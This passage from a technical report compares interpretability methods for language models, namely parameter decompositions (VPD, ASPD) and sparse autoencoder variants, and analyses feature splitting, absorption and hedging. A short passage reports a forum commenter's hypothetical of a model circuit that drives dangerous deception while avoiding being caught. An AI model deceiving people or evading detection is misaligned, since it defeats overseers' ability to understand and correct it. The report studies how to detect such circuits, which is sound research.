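The model has 67 million parameters, which is small even for SAE research, but decomposing it took a lot of compute. VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the model had trained on, whereas Karvonen's SAEs used 500 million. Each step also takes about five forward passes through the model, one with the original weights and four with masks, as well as running and training the much larger importance network. The researchers also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories and found its subcomponents cleaner, but that model covers a much narrower range of text.

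One way to reduce computation might be to decompose a model only with respect to a particular kind of text. The result would not be a complete account of the model, but it could be enough for studying or editing one behaviour.

Cao and colleagues took a different route to larger models in September 2026. Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), trains an SAE and a set of rank-one weight components together. Each latent of the SAE acts as the switch for one component, so the component contributes only on tokens where its latent fires. The loss is

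$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|r - \hat{r}\|^2 \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{c\ \text{on}} u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the input and output of the weight matrix, $r$ is a nearby activation in the residual stream and $\hat{r}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Both errors are local, so training doesn't have to send gradients back through the rest of the model.

They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, with an average of 32 active components per token. To test interpretability, they gave a language model five texts, four on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

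| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with an added local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

These results suggest that VPD doesn't yet work on larger models, but the developers of a competing method ran the VPD experiments. They used the same sparsity weight for VPD in all three models, although VPD's developers say that this setting often needs retuning. On Gemma-2-2B, pairs of VPD components were active on many of the same tokens, which could be a sign of poor tuning. However, Cao and colleagues report that adjusting the sparsity weight automatically, or ignoring low causal importances, didn't change their conclusions. An independent run tuned for each model would be stronger evidence.

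They also tested editing by removing the components with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and comparing the result with removing random components. In Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as random ones, while VPD's were no better than random. This test is less fair to VPD because the chosen features come from another SAE, and VPD, unlike ASPD, isn't designed to tie its components to SAE latents.

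In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices together, into 442,368 components. Earlier research had mapped in detail how the model completes a sentence about two people with the name that hasn't been repeated, and they found components that matched several of the known steps. Removing one pair of components from an attention head largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid the repeated name. But some components were broader than expected, such as one for tokens that follow any name rather than a particular one.

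ASPD reaches larger models partly by dropping two of the four requirements. Its loss doesn't make the components sum to the original weights, and doesn't test whether the output is preserved when unneeded components stay in. Cao and colleagues added VPD's loss terms for both requirements to a transcoder, which is a special case of ASPD in their formula, and found that this generally made the results worse.

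They also reintroduce an SAE, with a limit on its active latents, to determine when each weight component is on. If the "animal" latent fails to fire on elephants, the weight component attached to it also switches off for elephants.

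## Whether parameter decomposition avoids splitting and absorption

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* claims that VPD avoids feature splitting both in principle and in practice. It bases this claim on an argument about how training masks subcomponents and on two experiments. Neither the claim nor the argument covers absorption.

### Why narrow copies spoil the output

The argument depends on VPD's masks, which can leave an unneeded subcomponent partly or fully on. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, where the method's lead developers work, describes a good subcomponent as one that researchers can remove "(or not!)" wherever it isn't needed.

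Suppose a mechanism in the model acts on a two-dimensional plane, so that describing it properly takes two subcomponents. A decomposition could appear sparser by using many narrow subcomponents in the same plane, each aligned with one activation from the training text, and marking only the best match as important. This would work if the others stayed off, but VPD keeps switching them on, which makes the output too large and changes its direction to the wrong one.

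In a small example worked out for this report, the mechanism copies any activation in the plane unchanged. It is split into four subcomponents that copy the directions at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, instead of two perpendicular ones. For an activation at 45 degrees, the matching subcomponent alone gives the right output, so only one subcomponent is needed instead of two. But the four add up to twice the original matrix, so the remainder has to cancel the excess. With all four on and the remainder off, the output is twice as long as it should be. With only the matching subcomponent and the remainder on, the output is zero. Halving the four would fix the sum, but the matching one would then give only half the output by itself.

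An SAE has no comparable safeguard. A latent that is off adds nothing to the reconstruction, so a hundred narrow latents can have nearly the same decoder direction without interfering, as long as only one fires at a time.

### The capacity test

To check the argument, the developers decomposed the same four-layer model with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents (about 19,000 to 156,000). Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive, meaning active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same, so the larger decompositions weren't trading one for the other.

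(The main decomposition has about 10,000 live subcomponents by the count given earlier. The lower figure may cover only the MLPs, which are all that the transcoders in the comparison replace.)

Transcoders, by contrast, had nearly all their latents alive with dictionaries of both 4,000 and 32,000 latents. The developers trained per-layer transcoders, which each replace one MLP, and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and can write to several.

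The extra latents in a larger dictionary might represent new features instead of splitting old ones, so the developers also compared directions. They counted a latent as split if its output direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with those of more than one live latent in another dictionary. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0 per cent of the latents were split in the large one. For VPD, only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the half-size run had more than one match in the four-times-size run. The pattern was similar for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

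The capacity test is good evidence against splitting, but the comparison of directions is weaker evidence than the percentages make it seem. VPD subcomponents often have no match in another run. Even between seeds, the directions they write have an average best match of 0.48, which is below the threshold, compared with 0.81 for locally trained per-layer transcoders. This lack of matches would by itself make multiple matches rare. Counting multiple matches only among subcomponents with at least one match would be more informative.

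The developers report the same flat count in every model they have decomposed with VPD or its predecessor SPD, including toy models with known mechanisms. In one SPD experiment, something like splitting appeared as the sparsity weight increased, rather than as the dictionary grew. In their forum post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers attribute this effect to a faulty activation function that allowed negative causal importances.

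### An absorbed decomposition that passes the tests

In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a Cognitive Revolution interview that predates VPD, Lee Sharkey, one of the developers, called absorption a particularly pathological case of splitting. In his example, a dictionary has one latent for "elephant" and another for everything else that begins with e. The any-combination rule should prevent other kinds of splitting, but it may not prevent absorption. The narrow subcomponents in the plane interfere because they respond to one another's activations, whereas the two members of an absorbed pair don't have to respond to each other's.

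The derivation that follows is this report's own. Let a weight matrix $W$ read "animal" along $f_1$ and write $u_1$, and read "elephant" along $f_2$ and write $u_2$. The same matrix can be written in two ways:

$$W = u_1 f_1^{\top} + u_2 f_2^{\top} = u_1 (f_1 - f_2)^{\top} + (u_1 + u_2) f_2^{\top}$$

Each version consists of two rank-one subcomponents that sum to exactly $W$. In the version on the right, one subcomponent processes animals other than elephants, and the other processes elephants on its own. The activations are 0, $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, as in the running example.

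| Token | "Animal" ($u_1 f_1^{\top}$) | "Elephant" ($u_2 f_2^{\top}$) | "Other animals" ($u_1(f_1-f_2)^{\top}$) | Absorbing "elephant" ($(u_1+u_2)f_2^{\top}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another animal | $u_1$ | 0 | $u_1$ | 0 |
| Elephant | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | 0 | $u_1 + u_2$ |

On an elephant token, the "other animals" subcomponent has an activation of $(f_1 - f_2) \cdot (f_1 + f_2) = 1 - 1 = 0$, so it contributes nothing whether its mask is random or adversarial. The absorbing subcomponent likewise contributes nothing on every other animal. Both reconstruction terms are therefore zero, as they are for the separate version.

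Absorption lowers the sparsity terms. The average number of needed subcomponents falls from 0.6 to 0.5, as L0 does in the SAE version of the example. At VPD's published weights and batch size, the sum of importance minimality and frequency minimality falls from 0.00094 to 0.00076 per token. No other term changes, so the absorbed version has the lower total loss.

It also passes the test of whether explanations combine, because one subcomponent explains the output on a cat, the other explains the output on an elephant, and together they give the right output on both. A researcher looking for how the model treats animals in general would still find a subcomponent that is never necessary for the output on elephants.

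### What the derivation assumes

The example assumes that elephants are always animals. If the "elephant" direction appears alone, the separate version needs only its "elephant" subcomponent, but the absorbed version needs both, because "other animals" has to subtract the $u_1$ that the absorbing subcomponent wrongly adds. Absorption therefore reduces the average number of subcomponents needed only if "elephant" occurs with "animal" more often than without it.

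It also assumes that the two features are equally strong on every elephant token, though it only needs the ratio of their strengths to be fixed. If "animal" is always $c$ times as strong as "elephant", reading $f_1 - cf_2$ and writing $cu_1 + u_2$ gives the same result. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* also assumes a fixed ratio in its formal model of absorption.

The construction fails when feature strengths vary. If an elephant token has the activation $a f_1 + f_2$, the "other animals" subcomponent contributes $(a-1)u_1$. It adds $0.3u_1$ at $a = 1.3$ and subtracts $0.3u_1$ at $a = 0.7$. In both cases, removing the subcomponent changes the output, which the any-combination rule is designed to detect.

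The amount of variation needed to prevent absorption depends on the loss weights. Suppose that on a typical elephant token, "animal" adds 1.2 to the score for "yes" and "elephant" subtracts 1.0 from the score for "no", giving "yes" a probability of 0.90. Marking "other animals" as unneeded saves 0.0017 per elephant token in the sparsity terms. If the strength of "animal" is always 10 per cent above or below its usual value, the weighted reconstruction terms rise by only about 0.0004, so absorption still gives the lower loss. At 30 per cent they rise by about 0.004, and VPD gets a lower loss by marking both subcomponents as needed. The two losses are equal at around 20 per cent.

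Past that point, the objective neither rewards nor penalises absorption. If elephant inputs need both subcomponents either way, the separate, absorbed and partly absorbed versions all have the same sum, reconstruction loss and causal importances. This might help explain why VPD runs with different seeds agree so poorly on their rank-one matrices.

Ratios between features probably vary a lot in the later layers, where each activation depends on the surrounding text. They vary least in the first layer. The attention matrices there receive only the rescaled embedding of the current token, because this model encodes position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding anything to the embedding. Every occurrence of "short" therefore gives those matrices the same activation, and "starts with S" always has the same strength relative to "short". Crowding still works against absorption, because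 50,277 tokens share 768 dimensions and hardly any token can have a direction to itself. A subcomponent that reads the direction for "short" would also respond a little to many other words and write some of the S direction for them too.

### A reward for splitting in the frequency term

The same construction raises a problem for the claim about splitting. Suppose the model treats elephants like any other animal, so that $W$ is just $u_1 f_1^{\top}$. This is the case in which decomposing parameters should have a clear advantage over an SAE. But the matrix can still be split:

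$$u_1 f_1^{\top} = u_1(f_1 - f_2)^{\top} + u_1 f_2^{\top}$$

Again, one subcomponent handles elephants and the other handles the remaining animals, and each contributes nothing on the other's tokens. The average number of subcomponents needed per token is 0.5 with or without the split, so importance minimality doesn't change. But frequency minimality is higher for one subcomponent needed on half of all tokens than for two that share those tokens. Splitting therefore lowers the sum of the two terms from 0.00080 to 0.00076.

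The argument in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does not cover this case because its narrow copies all lie in the subspace that the mechanism already uses. The "elephant" copy here reads $f_2$, a direction that the original mechanism does not read. The loss in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has no frequency term, so it would be the same for the split and unsplit versions. VPD's term does not distinguish two unrelated mechanisms in one rank-one matrix from a single mechanism applied to two kinds of token.

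The capacity test suggests that this rarely happens on a large scale. If it did, larger decompositions should have had more and more live subcomponents, but the count stayed flat. The reward for it is small and depends on the same conditions as absorption does. The flat count is much weaker evidence against absorption itself, because the animal-elephant example has two live subcomponents whether or not the general mechanism is absorbed. A decomposition could absorb many of its general mechanisms without changing the count.

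### No published absorption score

There seems to be no published absorption score for VPD or any other parameter decomposition. VPD's developers don't mention absorption or address the nested case in their discussion of robustness, which covers lookup tables and the noise from unused circuits, or in their list of limitations, which includes weak adversarial robustness and the design of the importance network. Their method of grouping subcomponents wouldn't repair absorption either, because it groups those that the model needs on the same tokens, and a fully absorbed pair has no such tokens in common.

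Two published examples from the second layer's key matrix give some indirect evidence about absorption. One subcomponent responds to the word "it", and a broader one responds to words that often come before forms of "to be", such as "there" and "it". The broader one still responds to "it" even though that word has its own subcomponent, which is the opposite of absorption. This isn't a strict test, because "it" often appears without "is" after it, so the word isn't a true child of the broader category.

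In the other example, the developers changed the output of a subcomponent that recognises the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":(", so that the model predicts the letter "o" next. According to Goodfire, the edited model turns all emoticons into shocked faces. If a separate subcomponent handled semicolons, the edit should have missed winking faces. Reporting the edit's success rate for each kind of eyes would test this properly, and would also measure what matters most to someone editing a model.

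Researchers could also adapt the first-letter test by finding the subcomponents whose causal importance best predicts that a word starts with S. They would then check whether those subcomponents are causally important on "short" and, if not, whether another subcomponent writes the same direction. The main obstacle is that the model decomposed with VPD has fewer than half as many parameters as Pythia-160M, which already performs poorly on spelling tasks. A toy model with nested features would be easier to test, and researchers could vary the strength of the parent feature to see where absorption stops.

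### Comparison with transcoders

The developers also compared how well each method preserves the model's predictions at a given level of sparsity. They replaced all four MLPs at once and recorded the increase in cross-entropy. VPD did better than transcoders trained in the usual way, on squared error at each layer, at every level of sparsity they compared. To check that this result didn't depend on how they measured sparsity, they used three measures: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and the total number of parameters in the active parts.

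VPD's overall advantage disappeared once the developers retrained the transcoders on output KL divergence to match VPD's objective. The table shows the increase in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders under the three conditions described earlier. A dash means the paper gives no figure in its text.

| Method and training condition | All MLPs replaced, errors passed on | All MLPs replaced, original inputs | One MLP replaced |
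|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 | – |
| Transcoders, original inputs | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best | – |
| Transcoders, one MLP at a time | 0.56–0.99 | – | 0.13–0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders do as well as VPD or better when tested under the condition they were trained on, but can do several times worse under a different one. Cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern. The developers infer that these transcoders learn to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of copying what each MLP does. They regard VPD's higher loss in the matched tests as an expected consequence of its faithfulness.

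This is a reasonable reading of the transcoders' failures, but VPD's stability comes partly from its training, because random masking exposes it to conditions much like those in all three tests. A fairer control would train transcoders on a random mixture of the three conditions. If they became stable too, the difference would come from the training procedure rather than from working with weights.

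Absorption gives the same output with fewer active parts, which improves the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. A good trade-off is therefore not evidence against absorption.

The odd-one-out test of interpretability, which the developers also ran, has a similar limitation because it doesn't check for missing texts. A subcomponent for "every animal except elephants" would do well on it, since its texts are all about animals. VPD's scores on this test improved very much when the developers ignored causal importances below 0.1, which barely affects the reconstruction. With that threshold, subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained on squared error and better than those trained on output KL divergence. Cao and colleagues got much lower scores for VPD on other models.

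### Criticism of the approach

In the interview for The Cognitive Revolution, the host, Nathan Labenz, questioned how anyone would recognise a correct decomposition. He described a toy model in which SPD had produced 50 subcomponents that all stayed active, which the developers interpreted as a single mechanism of rank 50, and asked how they knew it was not 50 mechanisms. Sharkey answered that the amount of decomposition is adjustable, and that no decomposition of activations or parameters is simply right, because all of them divide a continuous object into discrete parts. He said that when decomposition goes too far, reconstruction gets worse and causal importances settle at fractions instead of near 0 or 1. Neither sign would reveal absorption in the animal-elephant example, where reconstruction is perfect and every causal importance is exactly 0 or 1.

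Goodfire acknowledges that newer activation-based methods, such as cross-layer transcoders and Matryoshka SAEs (a hierarchical design), have had promising results in reducing splitting. It objects that these methods use only each layer's inputs and outputs, so they reveal a lot about the structure of the data and less about the computation. The derivations above suggest that the structure of the data can also affect a decomposition of the weights, because the sparsity terms depend on how often each subcomponent matters in the training text.

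A commenter in the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objected to the reliance on sparsity across tokens, arguing that the circuits most worth understanding are useful on many tokens. For example, a circuit for a deceptive character trying not to get caught might be active on only about one token in 10,000 in pretraining text. But if it drove dangerous deception after later training, it would be active much more often, and a method that looks for rarely used parts might handle it badly.

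One of the developers replied that VPD can find parts the model uses almost constantly, such as the two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens, which are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens. The developer conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if they were all active on every token, and wasn't sure that it could currently separate circuits that are merely very common. In theory it should be able to, because separating them would lower the training loss unless they were perfectly correlated.

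Nested circuits fall between these cases. The model uses the "animal" circuit whenever it uses the "elephant" circuit, and sometimes without it. The two therefore aren't perfectly correlated, and the training loss rewards separating their tokens. But when their strengths keep a nearly fixed ratio, the absorbed separation has the lowest loss. Better optimisation, which the developer saw as the remaining difficulty, would then make absorption more likely.

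## Adding terms that constrain how features relate

None of the objectives in the previous sections directly penalises absorption that leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Several other training methods keep the usual reconstruction error and pressure for sparsity but add a term that depends on which latent supplies which direction, so an absorbed SAE can have a higher loss than an unabsorbed one. The calculations for the animal-elephant example in this section are again this report's own.

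### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, developed the SAE design that the MATS post mentions as a remedy for absorption, and named it after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and cut the list at several points. The latents before each cut form a prefix, and every prefix has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. The loss adds up the errors:

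$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of prefix sizes, and the last term revives latents that have stopped firing. The encoder runs once, so a latent has the same activation in every prefix that includes it.

In the main experiment, the prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 contribute only to the fifth. This favours general features at the start of the list. If the first prefix contained only one latent in the animal-elephant example, an "animal" latent would leave an average squared error of 0.1, because it would miss only the "elephant" direction, on a tenth of tokens. A latent that fired only on elephants and supplied both directions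 would leave an error of 0.4.

The same term discourages absorption. If the "animal" latent switches off on elephant tokens, the first prefix reconstructs nothing, and its squared error on those tokens rises from 1 to 2. The "elephant" latent can't reduce this error because it isn't in the prefix.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a tree of nested features. In a standard SAE, parent latents switched off when a child was present, while in a Matryoshka SAE they stayed on. They then trained SAEs on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its female-words latent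 still fired on the name.

### How much absorption remains

Suppose the first prefix contains only the "animal" latent, whose decoder is fixed at $f_1$, and the second contains both latents. The errors of the two prefixes have equal weight, and the L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ applies once, to the whole SAE. At absorption level $\delta$, the "animal" latent supplies $(1-\delta)f_1$ on an elephant token, so the first prefix misses $\delta f_1 + f_2$. The full SAE still reconstructs everything, and the total loss is

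$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = 0.1\,(1+\delta^2) + \lambda\,(0.6 - 0.1\,\delta)$$

This is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best level of absorption is 0.1 instead of 1, and the "animal" latent fires at 0.9 on elephants. The SAEBench score falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

Some absorption remains because the extra error grows with the square of $\delta$, while the reduction in the L1 penalty grows in proportion to $\delta$, so a small $\delta$ reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. In their artificial experiment, Bussmann and colleagues applied the L1 penalty to each prefix separately. The "animal" latent is therefore penalized twice, which doubles the optimal level to $\delta = \lambda$.

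The result changes if the number of active latents is limited. Suppose only one latent can fire on an elephant token. Full absorption leaves a squared error of 2 in each prefix without the "elephant" latent and 0 in the others, while firing only the "animal" latent leaves an error of 1 in every prefix. With five equally weighted prefixes and "animal" in the first, firing only "animal" gives a total error of 5. Absorption gives 8 if "elephant" first appears in the fifth prefix, but only 2 or 4 if it first appears in the second or third, so in those two cases absorption is still better.

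The protection also depends on a cut falling between parent and child. If both latents are in the same group, every prefix contains either both or neither, so absorption changes none of the reconstructions. Common parents are likely to come early, but a rare one, such as a feature for deception, might share a late group with its children. Drawing new cut points at random for each batch would sometimes separate them. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed and random cuts, and used fixed cuts on Gemma-2-2B because these scored slightly better.

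### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The main experiment used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 500 million training tokens and batch TopK. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard batch TopK SAE of the same width. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three.

This comparison is well controlled because Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs with the same settings and data order as the baselines, which came from the SAEBench collection.

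The Matryoshka SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 per cent for the standard one. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because absorption frees latents for other content. The gap was smaller in the model's predictions, and at higher L0, substituting either SAE's reconstructions gave similar cross-entropy. Training with five prefixes took about 50 per cent longer.

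The Matryoshka SAEs also did considerably better on SAEBench's tests of targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, their scores on most tests improved or held steady, while the scores of other designs often got worse.

### Feature hedging

The calculation above fixed the "animal" latent's decoder at $f_1$, but training can move it. Suppose the decoder is $f_1 + h f_2$, so that the latent adds a little of the "elephant" direction whenever it fires. The first prefix then makes an error of $h^2$ on other animals and $(1-h)^2$ on elephants. Averaged over all tokens, its loss is

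$$0.4\,h^2 + 0.1\,(1-h)^2$$

The minimum is at $h = 0.2$, because a fifth of animals are elephants. The prefix loss alone therefore moves the decoder to $f_1 + 0.2f_2$, which reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.08. As a result, the "animal" latent slightly indicates "elephant" even when the input is a cat.

*Feature Hedging* named and studied this fault. Hedging occurs when an SAE has a latent for one feature but not for another that is correlated with it. Squared error is lower if the latent includes part of the missing feature, so the reconstruction term causes hedging, which gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Absorption, by contrast, comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse as the SAE gets wider.

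The paper demonstrated hedging in an SAE with one latent and two features. The child feature was present in a fifth of the cases where the parent was, as in the animal-elephant example. The latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder. This agrees with the calculation above if we also let the latent's strength differ between elephants and other animals, which makes the best value of $h$ 0.236.

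A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixed latent fires on the same tokens as a pure one. The stronger penalty did help when the second feature could also occur alone, since a mixed latent then fires more often. With features that tend not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the other feature. Adding a second latent removed the hedging in both of these cases.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both on another 250 million. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that gets its own latent, the existing latent should lose that part. The researchers measured how far the old decoder columns moved along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the movement along random directions. Absorption shouldn't affect this measure, because a new child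 latent changes its parent's encoder but not its decoder.

Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even those with 65,536 latents had some. The researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

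The early prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are effectively narrow SAEs. *Feature Hedging* therefore argues that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. The absorption score doesn't detect this hedging because, in the example, an "animal" latent with some of $f_2$ in its decoder still fires on every elephant and supplies the full animal direction.

### Balancing the prefixes

The full SAE's loss reduces the hedging. If the "animal" latent adds $hf_2$ on a cat, the "elephant" latent can't remove it, because a latent's strength can't be negative. The full reconstruction therefore has a squared error of $h^2$ on animals other than elephants. It has no error on elephants, because the "elephant" latent supplies the rest of $f_2$. With equal weight on the two prefixes, the best value of $h$ falls from 0.2 to 0.11.

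*Feature Hedging* proposes giving each prefix its own weight $\beta$. In the example, a weight of $\beta$ on the first prefix gives

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda}{2\beta} \qquad h = \frac{0.2\,\beta}{0.8+\beta}$$

The first formula assumes the decoder is fixed at $f_1$ and applies when $\delta$ is at most 1. The second assumes no absorption or L1 penalty. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they give these values.

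| Weight of first prefix, $\beta$ | Absorption, $\delta$ | "Elephant" component in "animal" decoder, $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard SAE) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1 (standard Matryoshka) | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The two faults can also partly cancel out, because hedging makes the parent's encoder respond more to the child's direction and absorption makes it respond less. In an artificial test with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave an SAE with features very close to the true ones. When the children had probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, no single weight suited all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of one child and slight hedging with another.

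The researchers then trained SAEs with five prefixes and 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with $K = 40$. The whole dictionary had a weight of 1, and each smaller prefix's weight was a fixed fraction of the next larger one's. They trained ten SAEs for each fraction. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of 0.32, did better than a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation. It also did well on absorption. Higher fractions worked best for removing misleading correlations. The researchers couldn't explain this, because that test and targeted perturbation should measure much the same thing.

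### Penalising overlap between decoder directions

An absorbing latent's decoder column contains some of its parent's direction, so another approach penalises similar decoder columns. OrtSAE, introduced by Korznikov and colleagues in 2025, does this for each latent and its closest neighbour. At absorption level $\delta$, the two columns in the animal-elephant example have a cosine similarity of $\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which increases with $\delta$, so the penalty favours the unabsorbed version.

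The penalty also applies to the correct dictionary if the model's own features overlap. For example, if the model represented "cat" and "dog" with directions that had a cosine similarity of 0.3, training would push the columns for those features too far apart. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies a similar penalty to every pair of columns in a TopK SAE, to let researchers change one feature without affecting others.

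The choice of which directions to compare matters a great deal. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one latent's encoder and another's decoder. This is meant to discourage duplicates, such as several latents for "dog", but it can't detect absorption in the animal-elephant example:

$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_2 + \delta f_1) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

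The "elephant" encoder and "animal" decoder are also perpendicular, so the penalty is zero at every level of absorption. However, that design applies the penalty only to its top-level latents and also has a term that makes those latents reconstruct the activation by themselves. Any protection against absorption more likely comes from this reconstruction term, which works like a Matryoshka prefix.

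### Consistency across a batch

Jin and colleagues combine the overlap between columns with how strongly the latents fire. They argue that sparsity penalties encourage absorption because they consider each token separately, so nothing requires one latent to represent a feature throughout. Their C²R method (cross-sample consistency regularization) adds a term computed over a whole batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C²R}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\big)$$

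For each of the $D$ latents, $Z_i$ lists its strengths on every token in the batch, and $j(i)$ is the latent whose decoder column is most similar to its own. $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two columns, with negative values set to zero. Each norm is the square root of the sum of squared strengths. For a given total strength, the sum of two latents' norms is generally lower when one latent accounts for most of that strength, so the term discourages spreading a feature over several latents.

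The animal-elephant example shows how the parts of the term behave. It assumes a batch of 1,000 tokens, the usual probabilities and decoder columns of length one.

| Level of absorption $\delta$ | Total strength (L1) | Sum of the two norms | $\rho^2$ | C²R term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 572 | 31.6 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 541 | 34.1 | 0.5 | 17.1 |

The L1 penalty falls throughout, but the sum of the norms starts to rise once a third of the animal direction has moved. Jin and colleagues prove that this sum rises only when $\delta$ is above a threshold, which is lower when the parent often occurs alone. They checked 4,555 pairs of latents in trained SAEs and found that 88.1 per cent were above their thresholds. The other pairs had little absorption.

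Below the threshold, the sum of the norms falls slightly as absorption increases, but in the example the factor $\rho^2$ more than offsets this, so the complete term rises from the start. At low levels of absorption, C²R therefore works mainly by pushing decoder columns apart, as OrtSAE does. Unlike OrtSAE, it pushes harder on latents that fire often or strongly, which is meant to give rare or newly formed latents time to settle.

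Comparing all pairs of 65,536 columns would take too much memory, so Jin and colleagues split the latents at random into groups of 8,192 and look for neighbours only within each group. They do this on every fifth training step with five times the usual weight, and apply the same shortcut to OrtSAE. The added training time is small.

Both parts of C²R, the limit on which pairs it penalizes and the cosine factor, are necessary for a usable SAE. Applying the penalty to all pairs cut absorption further, to 0.026, but damaged the model's predictions and made the latents overlap more. Dropping the cosine factor damaged the predictions even more. Raising the weight of the C²R term from 0.1 to 10 steadily reduced absorption from 0.193 to 0.043. Jin and colleagues chose a weight of 5, the highest that didn't harm reconstruction.

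It isn't obvious that a penalty on the closest neighbour should help with a case like "short". By the earlier estimate, the "short" latent's decoder column has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with the main latent's. Squared, that is 0.005, so the penalty on the pair would be tiny even if they were closest neighbours. Absorbing latents may overlap more with their parents in the SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained, or the penalty may reduce absorption less directly.

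### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses the model's output only to choose latents between training runs. Like Gradient SAEs, it estimates a latent's effect on a token by multiplying the latent's strength by the slope of the next-token loss along its decoder direction. The training loss is still squared error, summed over Matryoshka prefixes.

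The procedure starts from a Matryoshka SAE in the SAEBench collection and runs in cycles:

1. Score each latent in the smallest prefix by the 99th percentile of its estimated effects.
2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90 per cent of the total score. This set is the core.
3. Start a new SAE with the core's encoder directions copied and frozen. Everything else starts afresh, including the core's decoder columns.
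4. Train the new SAE with the core included in every prefix, then repeat.

After seven cycles with a target of 320 active latents outside the core, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two cycles. The researchers used these 197 as a permanent core for new SAEs with targets from 20 to 640. As a check, they trained an SAE with a random core of the same size. That SAE soon made almost no use of its core, while the SAE with the selected core kept using its own.

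According to the paper's graphs, the new SAEs had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others. The text gives no absorption figures. At the lowest sparsity targets, the latents were much less interpretable according to the automated test.

Freezing a latent's encoder could reduce absorption no matter how the latent was selected, because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder. But if an "animal" latent already fails to fire on elephants when the researchers copy it, freezing preserves the fault. The random core doesn't separate the effect of freezing from the effect of the selection rule, because its directions were never useful. A better control would be a core of latents chosen by how often they fire. If it reduced absorption just as much, the output-based score would not be the reason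 for the reduction.

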